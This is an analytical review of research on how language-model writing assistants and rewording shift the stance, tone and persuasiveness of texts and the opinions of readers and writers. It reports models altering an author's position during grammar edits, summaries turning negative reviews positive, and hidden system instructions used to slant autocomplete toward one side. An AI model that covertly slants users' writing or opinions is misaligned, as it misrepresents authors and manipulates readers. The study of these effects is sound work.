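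In another check, the researchers told Gemma that it held political views at one of seven steps from extremely conservative to extremely liberal. As the instruction became more liberal, edits became kinder to Clinton and harsher on Trump. The score therefore responds to slant, but warmth alone could also change it, and no people rated the posts. The direction of the shift seems reliable for a topic like feminism, where Gemma's reversals ran 61 percent one way and 0.4 percent the other. The exact sizes of the shifts are much less certain.

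In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, people rated paragraphs that writers had produced with a model as clearer than the same writers' own by 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, and as more extreme in opinion by 4.5 points. The two ratings tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.52, so the paragraphs may seem more extreme partly because they are clearer.

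A follow-up experiment partly separated the added extremity from the gain in clarity. The researchers had the model write several versions and used software trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's stance. This cut the added extremity by 55 percent, from 7.4 points to 3.4, but reduced the gain in clarity by only 27 percent. Simply instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance lowered the added extremity to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

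In those follow-up trials, the model worked from the writer's bullet points, which is closer to drafting than to polishing. In the main experiment, some models received the writer's complete paragraph instead. The average change across 20 reader-rated qualities was 6.0 points when these models were asked to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 when asked to "rewrite" it, roughly half the 10.5 points when the model had only a number showing how far the writer agreed.

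A model can make opinions sound more extreme without biasing them toward one side. If supporters and opponents both sound surer of themselves, readers see a more divided public, but the average opinion stays the same.

### Essays written with a model's help

The main evidence for a shift toward neutrality comes from a trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini available to use as they liked. Of those 55, 28 had the model write little or none of their essay, and 27 had it write a large share. A second model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

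The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher in relative terms among the heavy users than among those who wrote alone. The heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong view about money may well be the ones who handed the essay over, and they would have written a neutral one by hand. A fully randomised comparison would set all 55 people with access against the 45 without it, but the reported one drops half of the 55. The questionnaires also asked about AI and writing habits but never about money and happiness, so we can't tell which of the neutral essays misstated their writers' opinions. Much of the task was also writing from scratch, which says little about polishing.

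Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. They took about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one that detection software had classed as AI-generated. On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human reviews 4.13. Differences between the papers can't explain this gap, because each paper had both kinds of review. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the gap as "a full point higher" in the abstract and as 10 percent in the results section, but it is 0.3 points, or about 7 percent.

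The content of the reviews differed more than the scores. AI reviews were more than twice as likely to mention reproducibility, while human reviewers commented more on clarity. The conference banned AI-generated reviews, so reviewers who submitted them anyway may already have been more hurried or more lenient than the rest.

### Correcting the grammar

Abdulhai and colleagues ran a much better test of polishing on 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote them in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, then got written feedback from an expert and revised them. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

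The researchers measured the distance between the embeddings of the draft and the revision. The students' own revisions moved their essays a little, in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further and nearly all in the same direction, into a region where no student essay had been. In the paper's examples, the models make the essays more favourable to the technology.

Models reportedly shift a text's opinion and tone even when asked only to fix the grammar. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps" America was not ready. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits and removed "perhaps". The edited sentence no longer makes sense because it still concludes that America is not ready.

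On average, though, the grammar edits were small unless the model also had the expert's feedback. GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.042 with feedback and 0.013 without it, while Gemini moved them by 0.033 with feedback and 0.012 without it. The feedback covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so the model presumably acted on some of the complaints about content even though it was asked only to correct grammar. An ordinary user who asks for a grammar check doesn't supply this kind of feedback.

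The "minimal edits" condition needs a similar correction, because its prompt asked the model to rewrite the essay and "keep to a similar word count", which permits changing every sentence. Without feedback, Gemini moved the essays by 0.35 under this prompt and by 0.04 under the grammar prompt, as measured on a second embedding. Asking a model to correct a text is evidently much safer than asking it to rewrite one.

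It is also unclear what these distances mean. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) used the same family of embeddings to study newer models, having GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. The rewrites scored 0.84 to 0.90 for similarity to their originals, where 1 would be identical and random pairs of stories scored 0.22. Van Nuenen took this as confirmation that the models had changed the style and kept the content, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues treat movement in the embedding as a change of meaning.

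Neither interpretation shows whether the essays' stance changed. An embedding of a whole essay reflects vocabulary, formality and argument together, and swapping "perks" and "cons" in one sentence would barely change it. Detecting a shift in stance requires reading the texts, or at least classifying their positions.

The two studies did find similar changes in style. Under every prompt, the models van Nuenen tested used fewer contractions, fewer words like "I" and "my", and longer words. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32 percent but didn't alter their direction. In the student essays, general revisions removed 40 to 60 percent of the pronouns. Without "I", a text can sound like a statement of fact instead of one person's opinion, which may be part of why readers find polished writing more confident.

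### Does the tone get warmer?

Abdulhai and colleagues counted emotional words in the student essays with a standard word list. The models' general revisions made positive words 37 to 54 percent more frequent and negative words 24 to 38 percent more frequent. The students' own revisions changed both frequencies by less than 5 percent. The phrase "roughly doubling" in the paper's introduction overstates the increase. Part of the increase may be a side effect of denser prose. The models cut pronouns and added adjectives, and cutting filler raises the share of every other kind of word.

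Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, got a different result partly from the same essays. They asked models to improve arguments from several collections, including three successive drafts of the self-driving car essays, other student essays, and very short arguments in English and German. The English texts became less positive, although earlier research had led Huber and Niklaus to expect the opposite. The short German texts became much more positive.

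Huber and Niklaus calculated how much each text's tone score changed, as a percentage of the original score, for Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest model they used. The score fell by more than 20 percent in 46 percent of the texts and rose by more than 20 percent in 27 percent. The average change was a rise of 629 percent, but the median was a fall of 15 percent. Averages of this kind are nearly useless, because a text that goes from 0.01 to 0.07 counts as a 600 percent rise. On the scale itself, which runs from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the typical text went from 0.13 to 0.11. Huber and Niklaus describe this very small change as a move toward a more neutral tone.

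The German exception may reflect how sentiment was measured as much as the language itself. The researchers used a different sentiment tool for German, and it rated almost none of the original texts as positive, so the polished versions could hardly be rated less positive. The models they tested date from around 2024, while the other findings on tone come from newer models. For the essays that both teams used, counting positive and negative words may give a different result from scoring the balance between them, because a text can gain both kinds of words while the balance hardly changes.

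### Neutral or one-sided?

The shifts toward neutrality and toward one side come from different tasks. The essay writers gave GPT-4o mini an open question, and a model with no position to work from tends to set out both sides. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave their models short texts that already took a side. In the experiment with human readers, the writers had also stated their positions first, and their opinions came out more extreme.

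The results also depend on how opinion is scored. The model that judged the essays could answer "neutral", but the score from 0 to 1 has only two poles, so when a model turns an insult about feminists into something bland and polite, the result counts as a move toward feminism. Some of the measured one-sidedness is therefore moderation, which mostly affects the ruder side.

The same tendency can produce both findings. Suppose a model moves every text a quarter of the way toward 80 on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). An opponent's text moves from 20 to 35 and looks more moderate, while a supporter's moves from 60 to 65 and looks more committed. If the collection starts with an average of 40, it ends with an average of 50, which is neutral but also ten points more favourable. If it starts with an average of 80, the average doesn't change. The shift a study reports therefore depends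 on the texts as well as the model, so a figure from angry tweets about feminism will not apply to work emails.

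## Does rewording change what readers think, feel or do?

A model can change a text a great deal without affecting its readers. Most researchers who compare readers of original and reworded texts have measured trust, feelings or intentions, and few have measured opinions. One of these responses doesn't reliably predict another, because a reader can trust a headline more and still reject its argument, or feel disgusted by a news story and keep the same view of the policy behind it.

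### Milder words in hostile headlines

Rewording might make people more receptive to partisan news from the other side. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested this on Republicans with opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, and the sentence that appeared below each one. From 20 recent headlines, they picked the ten that conservatives had trusted least in a trial. OpenAI's o3-mini, instructed to keep the facts, viewpoint and grammar, then replaced emotive words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism" and "license" with "permission".

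The researchers recruited 179 Republicans and excluded three who failed attention checks. Each person read all ten headlines, each randomly shown in its original or milder version. They rated from 1 to 7 whether each headline was trustworthy, whether it told the whole story, and whether they would be open to considering the article's perspective.

The milder words had no detectable effect. Trust rose by 0.05 points and openness by 0.04, while the rating for telling the whole story fell by 0.01, and chance could easily produce differences this small. Too small a sample is a poor explanation for this result, because the 95 percent confidence interval for trust, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from −0.07 to 0.17. An effect on trust of even a fifth of a point is therefore unlikely.

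Another 100 Republicans compared both versions of the headlines side by side and rated the milder ones as less biased against conservatives, by 3.7 points out of 100. Readers in the experiment saw only one version of each headline, as readers of real news do, and their ratings of bias showed no reliable difference. Researchers often evaluate rewording by asking people to compare two versions, but this method can evidently detect changes that ordinary readers wouldn't react to.

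### Reframed headlines

In a second experiment with the same ten headlines, Feroz and Kunst now let o3-mini rephrase whole sentences to lower the emotional intensity and match "a conservative communication style". They analysed the ratings of 348 people (176 Republicans and 172 Democrats).

This time the Republicans' trust rose by 0.37 points, their rating for telling the whole story by 0.15, and their openness to the article's perspective by about 0.3. Their rating of bias against conservatives fell by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 6. Democrats also trusted the new headlines slightly more, by 0.16 points, even though the headlines were a watered-down version of their own side's news.

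These effects are small. In the trial, conservatives' trust in a typical headline had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a rise of 0.37 is roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The ten headlines averaged between 3.4 and 4.0 in that trial, so a rise of this size would move most of them from just below the middle of the scale to about the middle. The effect was largest among people with little trust in the media. How strongly people identified with their political side made no detectable difference, so rewording may also work on committed partisans.

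Readers may not have been trusting the same claim in both versions. One original headline called Trump's attack on the Civil Rights Act a license to discriminate. In the new version, his stance was "viewed as permitting discrimination". The sentence below the original headline accused the White House of making it easier for businesses to discriminate when hiring. The new sentence described the White House's aim as simplifying hiring rules, which "could permit" discrimination. A Republican who thinks the accusation is false can still accept the new headline, because some people do view the order that way. Democrats' trust also rose slightly, which fits this explanation because a hedged claim is safer for anyone to believe.

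The model was still told to preserve every fact, but when 88 conservatives compared the versions, they reported a change in the factual claims in 38 percent of their judgements, against 24 percent for the milder words in the first experiment. To check whether this mattered, Feroz and Kunst adjusted for how similar in meaning raters had found each pair of headlines, and the results stayed the same. They were almost bound to, because both versions of a headline had the same similarity score, so the score could not explain a difference between them.

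Feroz and Kunst conclude that readers judge bias mostly by how a headline frames an issue, and much less by its individual words. The contrast between their two experiments supports this, although they ran the experiments three months apart with different participants. The successful version worked by softening the accusation. An editor might welcome that, since news reports normally attribute opinions to the people who hold them, but a columnist who meant to make the accusation might not.

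Neither experiment asked Republicans what they thought of the executive order itself.

### Simulated readers

Experiments on people are slow, so researchers may want to test a rewording on a model first. Feroz and Kunst repeated both experiments with simulated readers. They gave a model each participant's age, gender, race and attitudes, and had it rate the same headlines in that person's place.

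In the first experiment, o3-mini predicted that its own milder words would raise trust by 0.27 points, but the actual rise was 0.05 and could have been due to chance. Five other OpenAI models also predicted clear improvements on every measure. All six models did better on the reframed headlines and predicted the right direction for Republicans, but they still exaggerated some of the effects. Readers' ratings of bias fell by 0.16 points overall, while the models predicted falls of 0.30 to 0.58. Three of the six wrongly predicted that Democrats would respond negatively to the new headlines. GPT-5, the newest of the six, made the largest overestimates on three of the four measures.

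The simulated readers also responded for different reasons than real ones. All six models predicted that reframing would raise trust most among people who identified strongly with their political side, but this did not happen. In the first experiment, real readers who knew a topic from the news trusted headlines about it far more. A difference of one standard deviation in familiarity went with 0.87 points more trust, compared with 0.03 among o3-mini's simulated readers. A simulated Republican's trust apparently depends heavily on the wording, whereas a real Republican's depends mostly on whether they have heard the story before.

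A newsroom or a propagandist choosing rewordings this way could publish edits that have no effect.

### Emotional language and feelings

Khatiwada and colleagues asked readers about their feelings as well as their trust in an experiment with one original article and four rewrites. The article was about local US emergency managers preparing for disasters without counting on FEMA, the federal disaster agency. The table shows the average ratings readers gave the original and each combination of tone and framing before they learned that a model had changed the article. Bias, trust and imbalance are rated from 1 to 7, and feelings from 1 to 5.

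| Rating | Original | Neutral, balanced | Neutral, one-sided | Intense, balanced | Intense, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 5.00 | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.36 | 5.16 |
| Trustworthy | 5.38 | 5.27 | 5.20 | 5.44 | 5.42 |
| Arguments imbalanced | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.53 | 5.38 |
| Disgust | 2.62 | 3.07 | 2.80 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| Anxiety | 2.84 | 3.07 | 3.20 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
| Anger | 2.93 | 3.02 | 3.24 | 3.51 | 3.18 |
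| Surprise | 3.73 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.82 | 3.02 |

In the abstract, Khatiwada and colleagues write that extreme language reduced trust and worsened feelings, but in the introduction they write that tone had little effect and that framing had more influence. The ratings don't fully support either account. Readers trusted the intense versions very slightly more than the neutral ones, and none of the differences in the first three rows was statistically reliable. Leaving out the opposing side did not even make the arguments seem clearly less balanced.

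Both intense versions raised disgust by 0.74 points compared with the original, and the intense, one-sided version raised anxiety by 0.69. These differences were statistically significant. Anger also rose, but not significantly. Readers found the intense, one-sided version less surprising than the original. This evidence suggests that emotional rewording can upset readers without making them more suspicious of the article, which would be useful to a manipulator.

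However, the difference from the original may reflect more than emotional language, since the models also cut details. Even the neutral versions scored higher than the original on disgust and anxiety, though not reliably so. The fairest test of tone compares the two balanced rewrites, where disgust was 3.36 with intense language and 3.07 with neutral language. That gap is less than half as large as the gap with the original, and it was not statistically reliable.

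The readers may be a bigger problem. They came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The researchers discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written answers, which included AI-generated text, copied passages and hotel reviews, but kept the same people's numerical ratings. Readers of the original rated their happiness at 3.47 out of 5, higher than their anger or anxiety, which is odd for an article about disasters. The researchers also seem to have recruited people in batches for one version at a time. If so, the groups may have differed before they read anything. Because of these problems, and because the study used only one article, its result about feelings is tentative and should be tested again.

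### After learning that a model changed the article

Khatiwada and colleagues then told readers of the four rewrites that a model had modified the article, showed them the original, and asked the same questions again. Average trust fell by about 0.26 points out of 7, and chance alone would produce a drop this large about 4 times in 100. The abstract reports the opposite, that disclosure modestly improved trust. Trust did rise from 5.27 to 5.49 for the neutral, balanced version, but it fell from 5.42 to 4.87 for the intense, one-sided version. The change was not statistically reliable for any single version, and neither was the effect of disclosure in an analysis that combined trust with bias and balance.

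The disclosure may not have caused the drop. These readers had also just seen the original, and some may have rated the rewrite lower because they could now see what was missing. The researchers also had no group that answered twice without learning about the model, so they could not tell how much ratings change when people repeat the questions.

They also asked readers to imagine a model that makes distressing news less upsetting without changing the facts. About 29 percent said they would be comfortable relying on it without conditions, 34 percent if its summaries were clearly labeled, and 25 percent if a person checked them. Only 9 percent said they would not be comfortable relying on it at all. But people's willingness to use such a tool doesn't show that it would calm them. The neutral rewrites in this experiment did not reduce disgust or anxiety, though a calmer version of a more upsetting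 article might have.

### Summaries and shopping

The largest effect comes from product reviews. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had several models summarise Amazon reviews and media interviews. GPT-4o mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed in 26.42 percent of cases, averaged across the models.

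Some of those differences are probably labelling mistakes. When Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini's labels for 500 reviews, 92 percent matched the customers' own star ratings. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were also small or old, including GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, and current models may well do better. The rate also varied by type of text. Gemma 3 27B, the largest open model in the study, changed the label of 27 percent of reviews and 42 percent of interviews.

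The researchers then had 70 people read either original reviews or summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for the original reviews. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's press release about the study, describes this as "32% more likely", which understates the relative increase. The gap is 32 percentage points, but the relative increase is about 60 percent, since 84/52 is about 1.6.

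But Alessa and colleagues had picked summaries likely to have a strong effect. They told the paper's reviewers that they had used only cases in which a model turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. Readers of those summaries saw praise for a headset that its owner had not liked much, so it is unsurprising that they wanted it more.

Such changes are rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), each of four models made about 4 percent of reviews more positive in this way. If each of those summaries raised intended purchases by 32 points, the average over all reviews would rise by only 0.04 × 32 ≈ 1.3 points. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which three of the models made in 6 to 7 percent of reviews and the fourth in 21 percent. That change would presumably put buyers off,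 so the models' summaries might reduce sales overall, but the researchers did not test how it affects buyers.

The experiment also lacked a group that read accurate summaries. A summary is shorter than a review and leaves out most of the small complaints, so any summary might make a product more attractive. One of the paper's reviewers similarly objected that nobody had compared the models with human summarisers. The researchers replied that companies use models at a scale where human summaries are not an option. This is a fair point about deployment, but it doesn't separate the effect of the changed tone from the effect of summarising.

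People who read the positive summaries were willing to pay only 4.5 percent more for the headset. It is easy to say yes to buying an imaginary headset, so the price they named may be the better guide to how much they wanted it, though neither answer involved real money.

### What readers click on

Clicks are one of the few actions that researchers have measured outside a survey. *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) studied about 105,000 headline variations from Upworthy, an American website that showed different visitors different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent.

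People wrote those headlines, but a model could produce the same kind of variation in seconds. The effect is tiny for any one reader. Visitors clicked on about 1.5 percent of the headlines they saw, so one more negative word brought in three or four extra clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared. That increase is valuable to a site with hundreds of millions of views. The wording also affects which stories people read, whatever they then think of them.

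### Changing opinions

The headline, news and shopping experiments did not measure whether anyone changed their mind on a political question. Research on messages that a model writes from scratch gives some idea of how far opinions can move. In three experiments with 4,829 Americans, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (*LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, 2025) found that reading a model's persuasive message moved support for a policy by about 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with reading something neutral. Messages by ordinary people worked about as well. Readers found the models' messages more logical and less angry than those by people, so a message evidently doesn't need an angry tone to persuade.

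A much larger study suggests that models persuade mainly through information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point. The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a good part of the information they gave was false.

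Hackenburg's team also tried moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy in terms of the listener's moral values, for example by presenting environmental protection to a conservative as a matter of purity or patriotism. It did worse than simply asking the model to persuade. Feroz and Kunst cite earlier experiments in which moral reframing did help persuade people across party lines, so its success may depend on how well it is done. A model that improvises moral appeals in conversation could be worse at it than a researcher who carefully prepares a single text.

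These were conversations, in which a model can answer each objection as it comes up. Hackenburg and colleagues found them roughly 40 to 50 percent more persuasive than a fixed message. A reworded article is a fixed message, so it can't respond to a reader's objections.

### When the facts stay the same

Rewording moved choices by 50 percentage points in Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment, where both versions gave the same facts, but milder words in political headlines had no measurable effect. Readers of the disease problem had only the information in the question, whereas Republicans reading about Trump already had a view of him. Wording probably matters most when people have little else to base a judgment on, so it would have more effect for an unfamiliar product or an obscure local vote than for a famous politician.

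Rewording a text probably affects political opinions far more when it changes the argument than when it changes only the tone. Suppose an article in favour of a policy raises its readers' support by 3 points, the middle of the range that Bai and colleagues found. A livelier version with the same arguments can only be somewhat more persuasive. If it is a fifth more persuasive, it raises support by 3.6 points, 0.6 more than the original. A version rewritten to make an equally persuasive case against the policy lowers support by 3 points, leaving its readers 6 points below readers of the original.

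The smaller of these effects would be extremely hard to detect. For an 80 percent chance of finding a difference d between two groups, an experiment needs about

n = 16σ²/d²

readers in each group, where σ is the standard deviation. If σ is 30 points, a plausible figure for support on a 100-point scale, then a difference of 6 points needs 16 × 900/36 = 400 readers for each version. A difference of 0.6 points needs 40,000. Asking people for their opinion before they read as well as afterwards would reduce the number considerably, but it would still be in the thousands. Almost nobody has run an experiment large enough to rule out a slight effect of tone on opinion.

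A slight effect hardly matters for an individual reader. Reversals like those that Tsirtsis and colleagues found are the greater concern, because a reader of a reversed post sees an argument for the opposite of what its author meant.

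## Does a writing assistant change the writer's own mind?

A person who writes with a language model also reads its suggestions. If these favour one side, the text may lean that way without changing the writer's opinion, or the writer may come to agree with that side. The essay trial by Abdulhai and colleagues could not distinguish between these outcomes because it did not measure the writers' opinions. Other researchers have measured them, mostly in experiments with autocomplete, which suggests the next words as a person types.

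### Writing about social media

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) gave the first evidence that the writer's opinion can change too. In the study, 1,506 Americans replied to a post on a mock discussion page that asked whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When a writer stopped typing for about a second and a half, the assistant began to suggest text. The writer could accept it word by word, ask for another suggestion or keep typing.

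The researchers used hidden instructions to make the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to another that it is bad. A single instruction at the start was not enough, because the model's suggestions began to agree with writers who argued firmly for the other side. The software then added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both in place, 86 percent of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

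Another 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. In the unaided posts, 28 percent of sentences were favourable to social media and 38 percent were unfavourable. The supportive assistant doubled the odds of a favourable sentence, which would raise the share from 28 to about 44 percent. The critical assistant doubled the odds of an unfavourable one.

The writers then took a survey. Of those who had written unaided, 35 percent said social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the supportive assistant. The supportive assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These effects are small, but they came from a few minutes of writing.

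Participants earned $1.50 for the task, so they had a reason to accept suggestions and finish quickly. Those who took less than 160 seconds followed the model most closely in their posts. But people who took four to six minutes also wrote posts that leaned toward the model's view, and on average participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any help. Haste can't easily explain the survey result either, since agreeing with the model there saved no time.

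A weakness of the experiment is that it did not record people's opinions beforehand. The researchers instead asked people afterwards what they had thought before the task, and the assistant had shifted these recollections by 0.14 standard deviations. Randomly assigned groups of 500 rarely differ that much by chance, so some people had probably adjusted their memory of their old opinion to fit the new one, which would keep them from noticing that they had changed their mind.

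### Five more topics

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on new topics, with 2,582 people across two experiments. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting data.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, and some received suggestions from GPT-3.5, about 24 words at a time, that favoured testing. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the model's arguments before starting. A survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than unaided writers, on a scale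 from 1 to 5. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

Half a point on the 1-to-5 scale is equivalent to about 12 points on a 100-point scale. The persuasive messages that Bai and colleagues tested moved readers by only 2 to 4 points. The comparison is rough, because the topics differ and anyone who changes their answer on a five-step scale has to move by at least a quarter of its length. Still, autocomplete seems at least as persuasive as a finished argument.

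The second experiment added the missing baseline by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so the researchers could measure how far each person moved. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took the liberal side on some topics and the conservative side on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that when one participant typed "In my view", the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the assistant moved toward its side, while unaided writers did not.

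About 30 percent of the people with an assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words. Dolan, Science News and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* all report that these people's attitudes shifted too. But Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" such participants, which could mean only that the average shift remains when they are counted. If they also shifted when considered separately, the result is stronger than it looks, because they probably started further from the model's side than most. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions.

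### Warnings

In the 2023 experiment, roughly three quarters of the people who received slanted suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Only 10 percent of writers noticed an imbalance when the suggestions matched their opinion, compared with 30 percent when the suggestions contradicted it. Most also said the model had not affected their argument.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, since similar warnings have worked against misinformation. In their second experiment, they told some people about the assistant's bias just before the task and others just after it. Neither group's views shifted less than those of people who weren't warned. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. The result shows that a warning doesn't eliminate the shift, but it might still reduce it slightly. The experiment divided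 its 1,097 people among at least four groups, so it could easily have missed a reduction of a fifth.

Warnings also didn't make writers more careful in a follow-up study in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. Some of the 669 writers had to click through a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, once before editing the model's paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. They edited no more often than writers who saw no notice and were just as likely to prefer the model's version.

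In the main experiment of that study, writers preferred the model's paragraph to their own 63 percent of the time, although they had edited it in only 23 percent of cases. Just over half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. They may have thought it was better worded, or their opinion may have shifted toward the model's, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking a model for help. This probably keeps the first idea his own. But the writers in the experiment had also written their own paragraph first, and most still chose the model's.

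Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside each suggestion. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes something close to this, a display that shows writers, as they type, how similar their text is to the model's. In a small trial, people used it to decide when to paraphrase, but a paraphrased suggestion still contains the model's idea. Telling people an assistant's values may do more, since *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that writers then rely on it less. But relying on it less may not protect writers' opinions if people who accept none of its suggestions also change their views.

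### Why the opinion moves

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions persuade writers by giving them arguments they hadn't considered. This must account for some of the effect, since models that argue in conversation persuade mainly through information. But if it were the whole explanation, the list of arguments should have worked about as well as the assistant. The comparison isn't decisive, because people can skim a list but may read a suggestion more closely, since it arrives just when they need a sentence.

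Another possible explanation is that people come to believe a view by writing it. Psychologists have two main explanations for this. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when they have written something they don't believe, and they relieve the discomfort by coming to believe it. According to self-perception theory, people with no firm opinion work out what they think partly from what they have just said. Because the list had a weaker effect, Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by getting people to put one-sided views into their own writing. This doesn't explain why people who accepted no suggestions also changed their views, unless they wrote the same ideas in their own words.

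In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) propose that an assistant's suggestions displace the writer's own thoughts. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session on screen and asking what the person had been thinking. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," said one. Another had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Some who disliked the suggestions spent their time arguing against them, so they still wrote about the subjects the model raised. Yet the writers felt in control throughout because they could reject or change anything.

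Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, so reading the suggestions took up much of the time they saved on typing. Seeing at least one suggestion about a topic, such as loneliness, quadrupled the odds that the topic appeared in the post. It also raised the odds that people wrote about the topic entirely in their own words, by a factor of 1.65.

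Part of that link comes from the writer influencing the model, because a model continues whatever the writer is already discussing. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the supportive one wrote more about connections around the world.

Writers might also assume that a suggestion reflects what well-informed people, or most people, think. Of the writers whose opinion the assistant shared, 84 percent called it knowledgeable, and only 15 percent of those it contradicted said it was not. One of Bhat's interviewees began to believe the suggestions because they sounded as if someone had researched the subject. However, this is the least tested of the explanations. Participants' comments in the 2023 experiment gave little sign that they felt obliged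 to go along with the assistant, and Jakesch's team did not ask them what they thought most people believed.

Displacement fits the evidence best. It can explain why people's views shift even when they accept no text, and why a list has a weaker effect, since a list leaves writers free to think once they start writing. People may also adopt a view by writing it, and the two effects can work together, because people who spend five minutes on the model's topics also write about them. But no experiment has isolated displacement, and Williams-Ceci says the team's experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

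Autocomplete interrupts people while they are still working out what to say, whereas a polish button works on a draft that already contains their opinion. If displacement is the main cause of the shift in opinion, polishing should change the writer's mind less than autocomplete does, even where it changes the text more. If the main cause is writing or endorsing a view, publishing a polished post that overstates the writer's opinion could be enough to shift it.

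### From one session to an election

Naaman draws a large conclusion from these results, telling Science News that to flip an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". His claim assumes, among other things, that the effect lasts until people vote. Williams-Ceci's team measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, and Jakesch's team thought the shift in its own study was probably temporary.

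The best evidence on how long such effects last comes from studying people who argued with a model rather than wrote with one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed up with 2,782 people a median of ten months after they had discussed a British policy issue. Among those who had talked to a model, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9. Research on self-persuasion suggests that opinions people write out themselves may last longer, but this needs testing.

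Paid participants may also be easier to persuade than ordinary users. They write about a subject someone else picked, and Jakesch's team deliberately chose one on which few people have entrenched views. Someone who posts about an election unpaid usually cares about it and has already taken a side. But ordinary users are often in a hurry, and the participants who wrote fastest followed the model most closely.

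Few real assistants are likely to lean as strongly as the ones in these experiments. The researchers had to instruct their models to take a side, and they had to repeat the instruction to GPT-3 throughout the post. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered everyday political questions more neutrally than the five other models it tested, so the slant in Williams-Ceci's experiments probably came almost entirely from the instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models also shift texts without being told to, but the direction varies with the topic and sometimes with the model. The experiments therefore apply most directly to assistants that an operator slants on purpose, which takes only a line or two in the system prompt.

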